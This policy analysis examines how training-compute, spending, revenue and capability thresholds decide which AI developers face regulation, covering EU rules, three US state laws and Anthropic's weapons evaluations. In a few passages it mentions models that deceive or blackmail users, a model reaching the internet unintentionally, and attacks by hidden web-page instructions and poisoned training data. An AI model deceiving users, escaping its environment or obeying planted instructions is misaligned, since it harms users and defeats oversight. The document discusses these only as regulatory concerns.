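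When a developer does the post-training itself, the work appears in the same chip records as the pretraining. Modifications by outsiders are much harder to track. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. A regulator could realistically test a sample of the popular ones against the originals.

### Learning from a stronger model

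In distillation, a model called the student trains on the answers of a stronger model called the teacher. The student needs less computation because it can learn from those answers some of what the teacher learned from raw data.

In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary models with 60% less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also give a reduction of up to tenfold, which they use in their proposals. That figure relies partly on how much smaller distilled models are than their teachers, and a smaller model may also be weaker. A distilled model trained just under the EU threshold would match an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if distillation reduced compute by 60%, or with 10^26 FLOP if the reduction were tenfold.

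The most useful way to avoid a training-compute threshold is to train a student model on text from a teacher model that the developer never releases. Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It generates one trillion tokens of private training data, and a 70-billion-parameter student trains on 10 trillion tokens that include them.

| Step | FLOP | Counted for the student in the EU? |
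|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the material | 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training the student | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Student's official total | 5 × 10^24 | |

The student's training compute is half the threshold. Whether the developer has duties for the teacher depends on whether the rules cover models that a company keeps for itself, which is unsettled. The Commission has another way to bring the student under the rules. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points to Article 51(1)(a), which allows a model to be classed as having high-impact capabilities on the basis of technical tools and benchmarks, whatever its compute.

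Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two fixes. One would cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for all distilled models, to 10^24 in the EU. The first is better targeted because it would exclude students of weak teachers. But it requires developers to disclose the teacher, and a developer that copied a rival's model without permission has a strong incentive not to.

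A regulator could not detect such copying from the developer's compute declaration, even if the declaration were accurate. The rival whose model was copied can detect it more easily by looking for large volumes of systematic questions, though a determined customer will spread those over many accounts.

### The same ability for less computation

Each year, a given ability takes less compute to train, as developers remove duplicates and poor material from their data, adjust the training process and design better networks. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time, even if no developer trains them on a larger model's outputs or tries to evade the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

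In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) gathered evidence from a public leaderboard for open models. In about two years, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from roughly 39% to 77%. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

Comparing models by size exaggerates the saving in compute, because developers have trained small models on much more text. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 8B therefore had less than a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. Developers can also tune a model to a public leaderboard. The trend is real, but slower than the parameter counts suggest.

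Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that pace continues, the time until an ability slips below a fixed threshold is the halving time multiplied by log₂(C ÷ L), where C is the compute that the ability takes today and L is the threshold. For the EU's 10^25:

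| Compute the ability takes at first | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 (about GPT-4) | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (the largest Llama 3.1) | 10 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 1 × 10^26 | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

If a model was trained with ten times the threshold compute, the central estimate implies that a developer could reproduce it a little over two years later without crossing the threshold. The estimate covers pretraining up to 2023 and leaves out distillation and long reasoning, so the time may be shorter for mathematics and coding.

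By the same arithmetic, a threshold that kept covering one level of ability would have fallen from 10^25 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to about 2 × 10^23 in December 2026, since those 45 months contain about 5.6 halvings. That is close to the figure the Commission uses merely to recognise a general-purpose model. A threshold that followed the largest training runs would have risen to about 10^27, roughly 5,000 times higher. A drafter therefore has to decide whether the rule is meant to cover models with dangerous abilities or models at the frontier.

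*Model expansion* falls between drift and avoidance. A developer uses the parameters of a small trained model as part of a larger one, which then learns faster. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this saves 20 to 76% of the training compute, so a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24. The EU counts the computation behind both the small model and its expansion, but it cannot count the operations that the developer saved.

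A regulator could detect efficiency gains by running the same difficult tests every few months and recording the smallest amount of training compute used by any model that passes. If that amount fell below the threshold, the regulator would know that the threshold no longer covered every model with the ability it was meant to cover, whether or not any developer had meant to avoid the law.

### Splitting a run or reporting too little

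A developer can also hide some of its training compute by splitting the run across several data centres so that no outside company sees all of it, describing part of the run as an experiment, or reporting a false total. The evidence for this is more about developers' incentives than known cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to use doubtful counting rules to stay just under the threshold, and regulators who suspect this to respond with expensive audits.

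Splitting a training run among data-centre companies does not change the developer's obligations under most thresholds, because the model's total computation still counts, but it avoids checks that depend on how much computation each company supplies. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes how SB 1047 would have required data centres to verify a customer's identity only if the customer used enough computation to train a covered model, which meant 10^26 operations. A developer that divided 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among four companies would have used 3 × 10^25 at each, so none would have had to verify its identity.

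Slow connections between distant sites used to discourage splitting training across them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that reinforcement learning weakens this obstacle because the machines need to exchange fewer parameter updates. Hooker doubts that anyone could trace training spread across many participants' own hardware.

Heim and Koessler count outside verification among the strengths of training compute as a measure. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. To catch a split training run, cloud companies would have to report smaller amounts to one authority, which could add them up by customer and corporate group. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to report on it, so an inspector would have to compare the declared total with the site's chips, electricity and operating hours. A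 false total within the Commission's 30% tolerance would probably go unnoticed.

### Several small models working together

Products increasingly combine several models. One may plan a task, others may carry out the steps, and another may check the results. Hooker observed in 2024 that no rule specified whether a threshold applied to each model or to all the models in the system, although the system could be more capable and riskier than any single model in it.

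The Commission's counting rule for merged models does not cover models that only exchange messages. Four models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would total 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if merged, but if they work as a team of separate models, none of them reaches the EU threshold.

Adding up the training compute of all the models in a system would be a poor remedy. A translation app that used three models, one each for speech recognition, translation and voice, would cross the threshold if each had been trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, yet it would pose no unusual danger. A hundred copies of a single capable model would count only once, even if they split the work of an attack.

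It is also unclear how much a team of models gains. Hooker cites studies in which models do better with tools or other models than alone, but none that expresses the gain as training compute. The closest measurements come from running one model many times on the same problem. They show large gains in coding, where a program can test each answer, but reveal little about tasks in which the team itself has to recognise the right answer. A regulator would notice a dangerous team only by testing the assembled system, or by finding that one customer's requests to several models were part of a single operation.

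### Harm from models that no threshold covers

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The software was written to help defenders test their own systems. The weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, but AI let them work faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

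The agency did not publish the training compute of the models involved. Some cheap open models are certainly below the EU threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of that amount of compute. But the resellers may offer models well above the threshold. So the report is good evidence that attackers do not need the newest frontier model, but weaker evidence that models below the threshold caused the rise.

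Lowering the threshold would not have stopped these attacks either. Even a developer that had tested its model and reported the results could not have recalled the copies attackers had downloaded. The attacks used familiar weaknesses, so better security at the targeted organisations would probably have prevented more harm than another duty on developers.

At least one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded President Biden's 10^23 threshold for such models by a factor of six, and Hooker saw no sign that it was much riskier than its predecessors. She also found that developers could easily avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material. The general threshold of 10^26, a thousand times higher, would then apply, and some models trained that way can still work with biological sequences.

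Setting a lower threshold for each field has its own difficulty. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a great many laboratories. They add that data quality matters more for such tools, which makes compute a poor guide to their danger. The software that chose the target at Zaporizhzhia ran on a small civilian computer, and no training-compute threshold now in force was designed for software like it.

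### Ordinary models above the threshold

A fixed threshold misses some dangerous abilities and also covers a growing number of ordinary models. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP, with the number added each year also growing.

A high compute threshold spares small firms only while it is expensive to reach, and computation is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. They also note that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. At that pace, the same run would cost about $1 million by 2030.

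Some models also need more compute for reasons unrelated to danger. Hooker points out that each additional language adds to the compute a model needs, so a threshold places a greater burden on developers that serve many languages. Two models trained with the same amount of compute also count as equally risky under a threshold, even if one has had careful safety training and the other none.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. Auditors would examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. There would always be models to examine, but how many would depend on which models are ranked. Hugging Face listed more than a million in late 2024, and 5% of those would be over 50,000, while 5% of a list of 200 notable models would be ten. Developers also could not know before a training run where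 their model would rank at the end of the year, so the proposal gives up the main practical advantage of using training compute.

Heim and Koessler mention another kind of moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Developers could calculate it in advance if they knew how much compute that run used, but the leading companies no longer publish these figures. A much larger run by one company would also raise the threshold and immediately release its rivals from duties, even though their models had not changed.

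### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which size.

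Heim and Koessler accept some of this criticism. They too call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because it predicts a model's prediction error, which predicts its ability, which predicts its risk, and each of those links is loose. They argue that a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, using a number that is easy to calculate and available before training. Tests of the model should then determine which safety measures it needs. They add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

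Several of their supporting claims have not held up well. They expected post-training to stay small, but within about a year xAI was reportedly spending as much on it as on pretraining. They considered it unlikely that post-training methods would let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones. That still holds for many tasks, where the gains level off, but o1-mini and its successors came close to doing this in mathematics and coding. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but o1 came out in September 2024, only four months after the paper first appeared.

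The claim that training-compute thresholds are hard to circumvent depends on developers' methods staying the same. It also depends on treating efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention, which is fair to developers but does not help a regulator whose threshold has stopped working.

Hooker's strongest point, that training totals ignore gains at inference, has become more important. Ansari found in September 2026 that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging arrangements all attach no duty to inference. Two of her other criticisms are now weaker. Hooker worried that thresholds might have no practical effect because no existing model had reached 10^26, but models have since done so. She also complained that nobody had specified how to count compute, and the Commission has now answered many of her questions. Her prediction that thresholds will fail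 to reduce risk remains untested, since the Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026.

The best models still tend to be large, which is the observation most favourable to thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this point about language models in general, and Ord repeated it in 2025, reasoning that models with huge training runs also benefit from extra inference. The pattern is hard to check for the newest models because their developers keep training-compute totals secret. But it explains why Ansari would still keep thresholds as a preliminary screen, despite rejecting the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier.

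The defence of the threshold as a preliminary screen does not adequately address dangerous models that fall below it. When a harmless model is above the threshold, further testing can show that some precautions are unnecessary, and its developer can drop them. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no further scrutiny unless a regulator happens to notice it. Most of the routes described above make it more likely that a model will fall below the threshold, which strengthens the case for a separate, low threshold for notification.

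## Regulating the developer instead of the model

Training compute is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do, but the companies that build the most capable models are still few and easy to identify. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed making those companies the regulated unit. They argued that whether a frontier AI law applies should depend on facts about the developer, such as its spending, and that the law's duties should cover the developer's conduct as a whole. Lawmakers can also adopt firm-wide duties without a spending trigger, as three American states have since roughly done.

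### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research counts if it aims at a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The $1 billion figure is an illustration. A legislature could choose another sum, or count only spending on computing power.

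A company knows its budget before the year begins, so duties triggered by spending can apply before a training run starts. Legislators can read a company's accounts even if they can't follow changes in training methods. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a handful of firms. If a developer switches from larger training runs to longer reasoning, the rule still covers it unless its spending falls below the threshold.

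Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute rules for leaving hard questions about which operations count as training. The sample text has the same weakness, since someone would have to decide which engineers, servers and data purchases count as research, and what level of ability matches typical human cognition. A company near the spending threshold could relabel some research as product maintenance to stay below it. This hardly matters for the largest developers, since a company that spends $5 billion on research would have to disguise four-fifths of it.

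### Why developers resemble banks more than drug companies

American drug law applies most of its requirements to individual products. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a drugmaker's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Many bank rules instead depend on features of the institution, such as its size. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky.

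Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on one system while its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep probing it. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read, or plant material in the training data that makes the model misbehave months later. Such attacks could disrupt businesses across the economy even if the model had no catastrophic abilities.

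The comparison fits a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because the developer can repair it, monitor it or switch it off. An open-weight model is more like the pill, because the developer's later conduct makes little difference to copies that others have already downloaded.

### HB 1709 and the trouble with regulating every use

Ball and Ramakrishnan also had to explain why lawmakers should not simply regulate what people do with AI. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until mid-March 2025 and that resembled bills in at least a dozen other states. It would have required developers, distributors and larger corporate users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions had a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things.

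The bill treated anything that could materially affect the outcome as a decision, including small steps along the way. An employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment just to post the advertisement, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees it. It might have needed another to use a language model to help with the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted as a user, but a larger employer would have had the same problem. They expect such paperwork to push decisions about AI up to senior management, even though the benefits of new general-purpose technologies usually come from many people experimenting.

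HB 1709 is easy to criticize because most of these problems come from one broad definition. The EU's AI Act also regulates hiring software but exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, so a law can regulate a use without covering every step towards it.

Their other argument is harder to answer. A model may develop a tendency to deceive during training, and an employer who buys access to the model has little chance of finding it. If an AI system might blackmail its users, relying on those users to prevent it makes no sense. A better definition of "use" would not solve this problem, so rules on uses must be combined with duties on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in turn, accept that some rules on uses may be justified.

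### Risks outside any single model

A rule about models also misses some dangers inside the company. If a foreign government steals a training method that makes powerful models far cheaper to build, the developer's own models do not change, so testing them would not reveal the theft. Testing also would not reveal that a badly vetted employee had sabotaged the software that monitors those models, or that the company had quietly abolished the committee that reviews such risks.

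Two models can also be dangerous together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a weaker model has some. Each might pass its own tests. A developer might also keep its best model unreleased and use it to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the strategies and staff around the model.

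An unreleased model can also do harm outside the company. Suppose a research model gains unintended internet access during training. The developer would have to stop the run, cut the connection and find out what the model had done, perhaps months before any planned release.

A rule that took effect on release would come too late in this case. A test of the model's abilities would not show whether the developer had secured its networks or could halt the run quickly. The case is a good argument for duties that cover the whole firm, but a weaker one for a spending trigger, since a law could apply as soon as a developer starts a training run of 10^26 operations and still require it to secure its networks. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard combining a compute trigger with firm-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step.

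### Three state laws with the same two figures

California adopted a mixture of this kind in September 2025 with SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It builds up its scope in three definitions:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model.
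- A *frontier developer* is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer with "annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of its affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controller.

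A developer falls under the law based on its model's training, and its corporate group's revenue determines how much it must do. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same definitions, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions*. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 through SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

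| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a large frontier developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
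| Start | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks from 2028 |

Both figures are partly political. A committee of the California State Assembly added a revenue test of $100 million to protect start-ups. According to a second California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers later raised it to $500 million to answer opponents. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

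New York's act, as first signed, applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered models that those developers distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a switch to a revenue test to match California's, according to the National Law Review. The amended definitions no longer mention distillation.

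Ball and Ramakrishnan had worried that states would count compute differently, so that one state's law would cover a model and another's would not. California, New York and Illinois have mostly avoided this by copying each other's wording, but one difference could still matter. Suppose a hospital group downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that. In California and New York, the group is not a frontier developer because it has not itself used enough computing power. Illinois omits that wording and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which include the original training run. A court would probably exempt the hospital group, but the text does not clearly do so.

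All frontier developers must publish a short report when they offer a new frontier model to others, must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers cybersecurity, internal governance and the models they use only in-house. They send state officials a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

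Much of this is what Ball and Ramakrishnan asked for, but the duties still depend heavily on models. The framework must protect unreleased model parameters but need not mention algorithms, so the law would probably still not cover the stolen training method. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an unreleased model reached the internet without deceiving or hurting anyone, its developer would not have to report an incident, and officials might learn of it only from a quarterly summary. Companies also still write their own frameworks, and *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's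 safety practices to be adequate.

### Three imagined firms

Developers can be established laboratories, well-funded research start-ups that have not yet sold anything, or small teams that trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law with another combination of thresholds: 10^26 operations and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year.

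| | Established laboratory | Research start-up | Small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | None | $20 million |
| AI research spending this year | $15 billion | $1.2 billion | $30 million |
| Training spending in the past year | $6 billion | $400 million | $8 million |
| The three state laws | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
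| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| ARI's proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The choice between revenue and spending makes a large difference to the start-up but none to the laboratory, which gets the same result under all the rules. The state laws require a developer to publish its short report when it offers a model to others, which the start-up has not done. Because it has no revenue, it also has no duty to write a framework or to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself therefore has almost no duties, although unreleased models are one of the main reasons to regulate developers.

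Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a developer can afford to comply, but a poor test of whether it works at the frontier. A revenue test also takes effect late. If the start-up earned $100 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger includes planned spending as well, so it would apply at once.

None of the rules in the table covers the small team. Only the EU's presumption at 10^25 operations would cover it, and only if the team offered the model in Europe. New York's original distillation clause would not have covered the team, because the act applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models.

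### An agreement with six named companies

The White House has avoided these definitional problems by naming companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

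The commitments concern how each company runs itself, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. Nobody can dispute whether a signatory is covered, and no company can escape coverage by redesigning a model. But the list does not grow when a seventh company reaches the frontier. Names also change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI where other reports list SpaceX. A binding text would need rules for when a signatory merges, splits or moves its AI work to another company.

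The larger weakness is enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. If it does, it will need a criterion for adding companies, and will again have to use compute, revenue or spending.

### Subsidiaries and contractors

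The state laws support Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply that a developer could not easily escape regulation by dividing its work among subsidiaries. All three add up affiliates' revenue. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which should stop two related companies from avoiding the rules by each training half a model. California's definitions have no such phrase.

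The weak point of this approach is its reliance on control. If a company with $50 billion in revenue takes a 40% stake in the research start-up, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer only if that stake amounts to control. New York and Illinois at least require large developers to disclose their owners. The New York State Senate (2026) amendment requires private ones to name everyone who holds 5% or more. But the start-up would not have to file, because the duty applies only to developers that are already large.

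A spending trigger works better when developers use contractors. If a developer pays another firm $300 million to prepare data and run experiments, that money is still part of the developer's research budget. The developer's duties must also cover the contracted work, because a contractor's employee can leak an algorithm as easily as one of the developer's own. Illinois partly provides for this by having auditors examine controls over contractors. Careful drafting can largely meet this objection.

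### A cheap but capable newcomer

Ball and Ramakrishnan call under-inclusion perhaps the more concerning objection. If small developers could build models that help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the rule would still be necessary, even if it was not enough, because the largest developers would still create distinctive risks. If only a few firms behind the frontier had the dangerous ability, a second law could cover them. If the ability spread widely, governments might strictly limit who may possess or use such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they admit that they have no very good answer for the remaining risk.

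This argument supports regulating large developers as well as others, but the objection still applies. California's legislature took much the same position, finding in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

Lowering the threshold could hinder start-ups. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and warns that audits and tests before release could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups on their way to the frontier. The states' two levels of duty reduce that burden. They also show how a law could cover small teams, by requiring developers of any size to report serious incidents and reserving the expensive duties for large ones.

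### Foreign developers and models anyone can download

The state laws cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. New York and Illinois can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a Chinese company without American offices or assets could ignore them. The laboratory in the table has assets at risk, but $3 million is 0.015% of its annual revenue.

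Many foreign models would also fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A threshold based on spending might cover a large Chinese developer, but American inspectors still could not enter its offices to check its security or how it handles unreleased models.

Open weights weaken developer regulation even when the developer is American. The state definitions of "deploy" include making a model available for others to copy and modify, so an American developer has to publish its report before or at the time of an open release, and a large one has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. These duties are useful because release is the developer's last chance to hold the model back. After release, the developer cannot report incidents it never hears about, and someone who removes the safeguards with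 a little fine-tuning is not a frontier developer under California or New York law. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not deal directly with either foreign or open-weight developers, and the objection applies fully to models that are both foreign and open-weight.

American companies already use such models. Airbnb, for example, has used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. The state laws put no duties on a company that only uses a model someone else has trained.

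If American officials cannot enforce a rule against a developer, a drafter could place the duty on a customer within their reach instead. For example, a government department could bar certain models from work done under its contracts, as long as it could find out which model a supplier had built into its product. The bar would not affect a criminal who downloads one of those models.

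## Regulating by measured capability

A rule could apply to any model that can do a specified dangerous task, such as helping a team design a new biological weapon, regardless of who built the model or how much compute it took. Such a rule would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to build and came from an unknown developer, but not an expensive, harmless one. ARI's proposed federal law starts with training compute and spending, but calls for the regulator to move eventually to a workable definition based on capabilities. The European Commission can already designate a model for its capabilities even if its training compute is below the EU threshold. Most working examples of capability triggers, however, are in AI companies' own safety policies.

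### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

The drafter of a capability trigger has to describe a threat, choose a test that stands in for it, turn the results into a score, set a cut-off, and decide what happens when a model reaches the cut-off. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a developer's published report on its tests of a new model), a model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

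Nobody can measure that ability directly without trying to make a weapon. Anthropic instead gave experts 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders then scored the reports, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

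The time saved suggests a powerful assistant, but the feasibility scores suggest that its plans would mostly fail. Anthropic gave more weight to the failures, as it had in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 listed weaknesses it considered "disqualifying" for CB-2. That is a fair reading of a threshold about replacing experts, since a tool that only speeds experts up does not replace them. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. Without a stated cut-off, a regulator could reach the opposite decision from the same scores, and nothing in writing would settle the matter.

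Anthropic also judges new models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. In June, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then made its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and cleared Opus 5.5 partly because that model's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons are reasonable if the earlier model was clearly below the threshold, but if the earlier decision was close, several modest improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single comparison showing it.

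Anthropic adds safeguards before a model reaches CB-2. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that many real decisions fall in the grey area before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and proposes warning levels there, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. A statute could use such levels to require a notice early and costly precautions later. The version of Anthropic's own policy adopted in February 2026 instead puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's system card for Mythos Preview. An overall assessment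 suits a company facing ambiguous results, but whether a legal duty applies must have a yes-or-no answer.

### Why a test might miss a sudden jump

Mowshowitz expects that a future model will bring a step change, or that someone will find a way around the failures that now limit these models. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation in its chapter on misaligned models: relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

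A simple calculation shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any one is wrong, and the model's errors are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

If the success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, a grader who marks individual steps would see a modest gain, even though the chance of a working plan more than triples. Grading whole plans measures the threat more directly, but a small sample can mislead. If 11% of plans work, about a third of tests with ten plans will contain no successes.

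People outside the company can also cause the jump. For example, a user might pair the model with a program that checks its citations, which would remove one of the failures Anthropic relied on. The developer would have tested the model without that program and, if the model was open-weight, could not correct the copies people had already downloaded.

### How tests understate a model

Dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this is when developers find a model's abilities and tendencies hardest to determine. They add that researchers still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. In their view, one purpose of regulation is to gather evidence to settle these questions, so a law that applies only after someone has proved the danger starts too late.

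Testers also often work on an unfinished version. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI models' abilities, dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before the release, and elsewhere calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". The developer may meanwhile be using the model in its own research. ARI sees evidence that models can reach dangerous thresholds inside a company before the public has access to them, and would apply its rules to internal use as well. A capability trigger therefore needs scheduled tests during training and after any major change.

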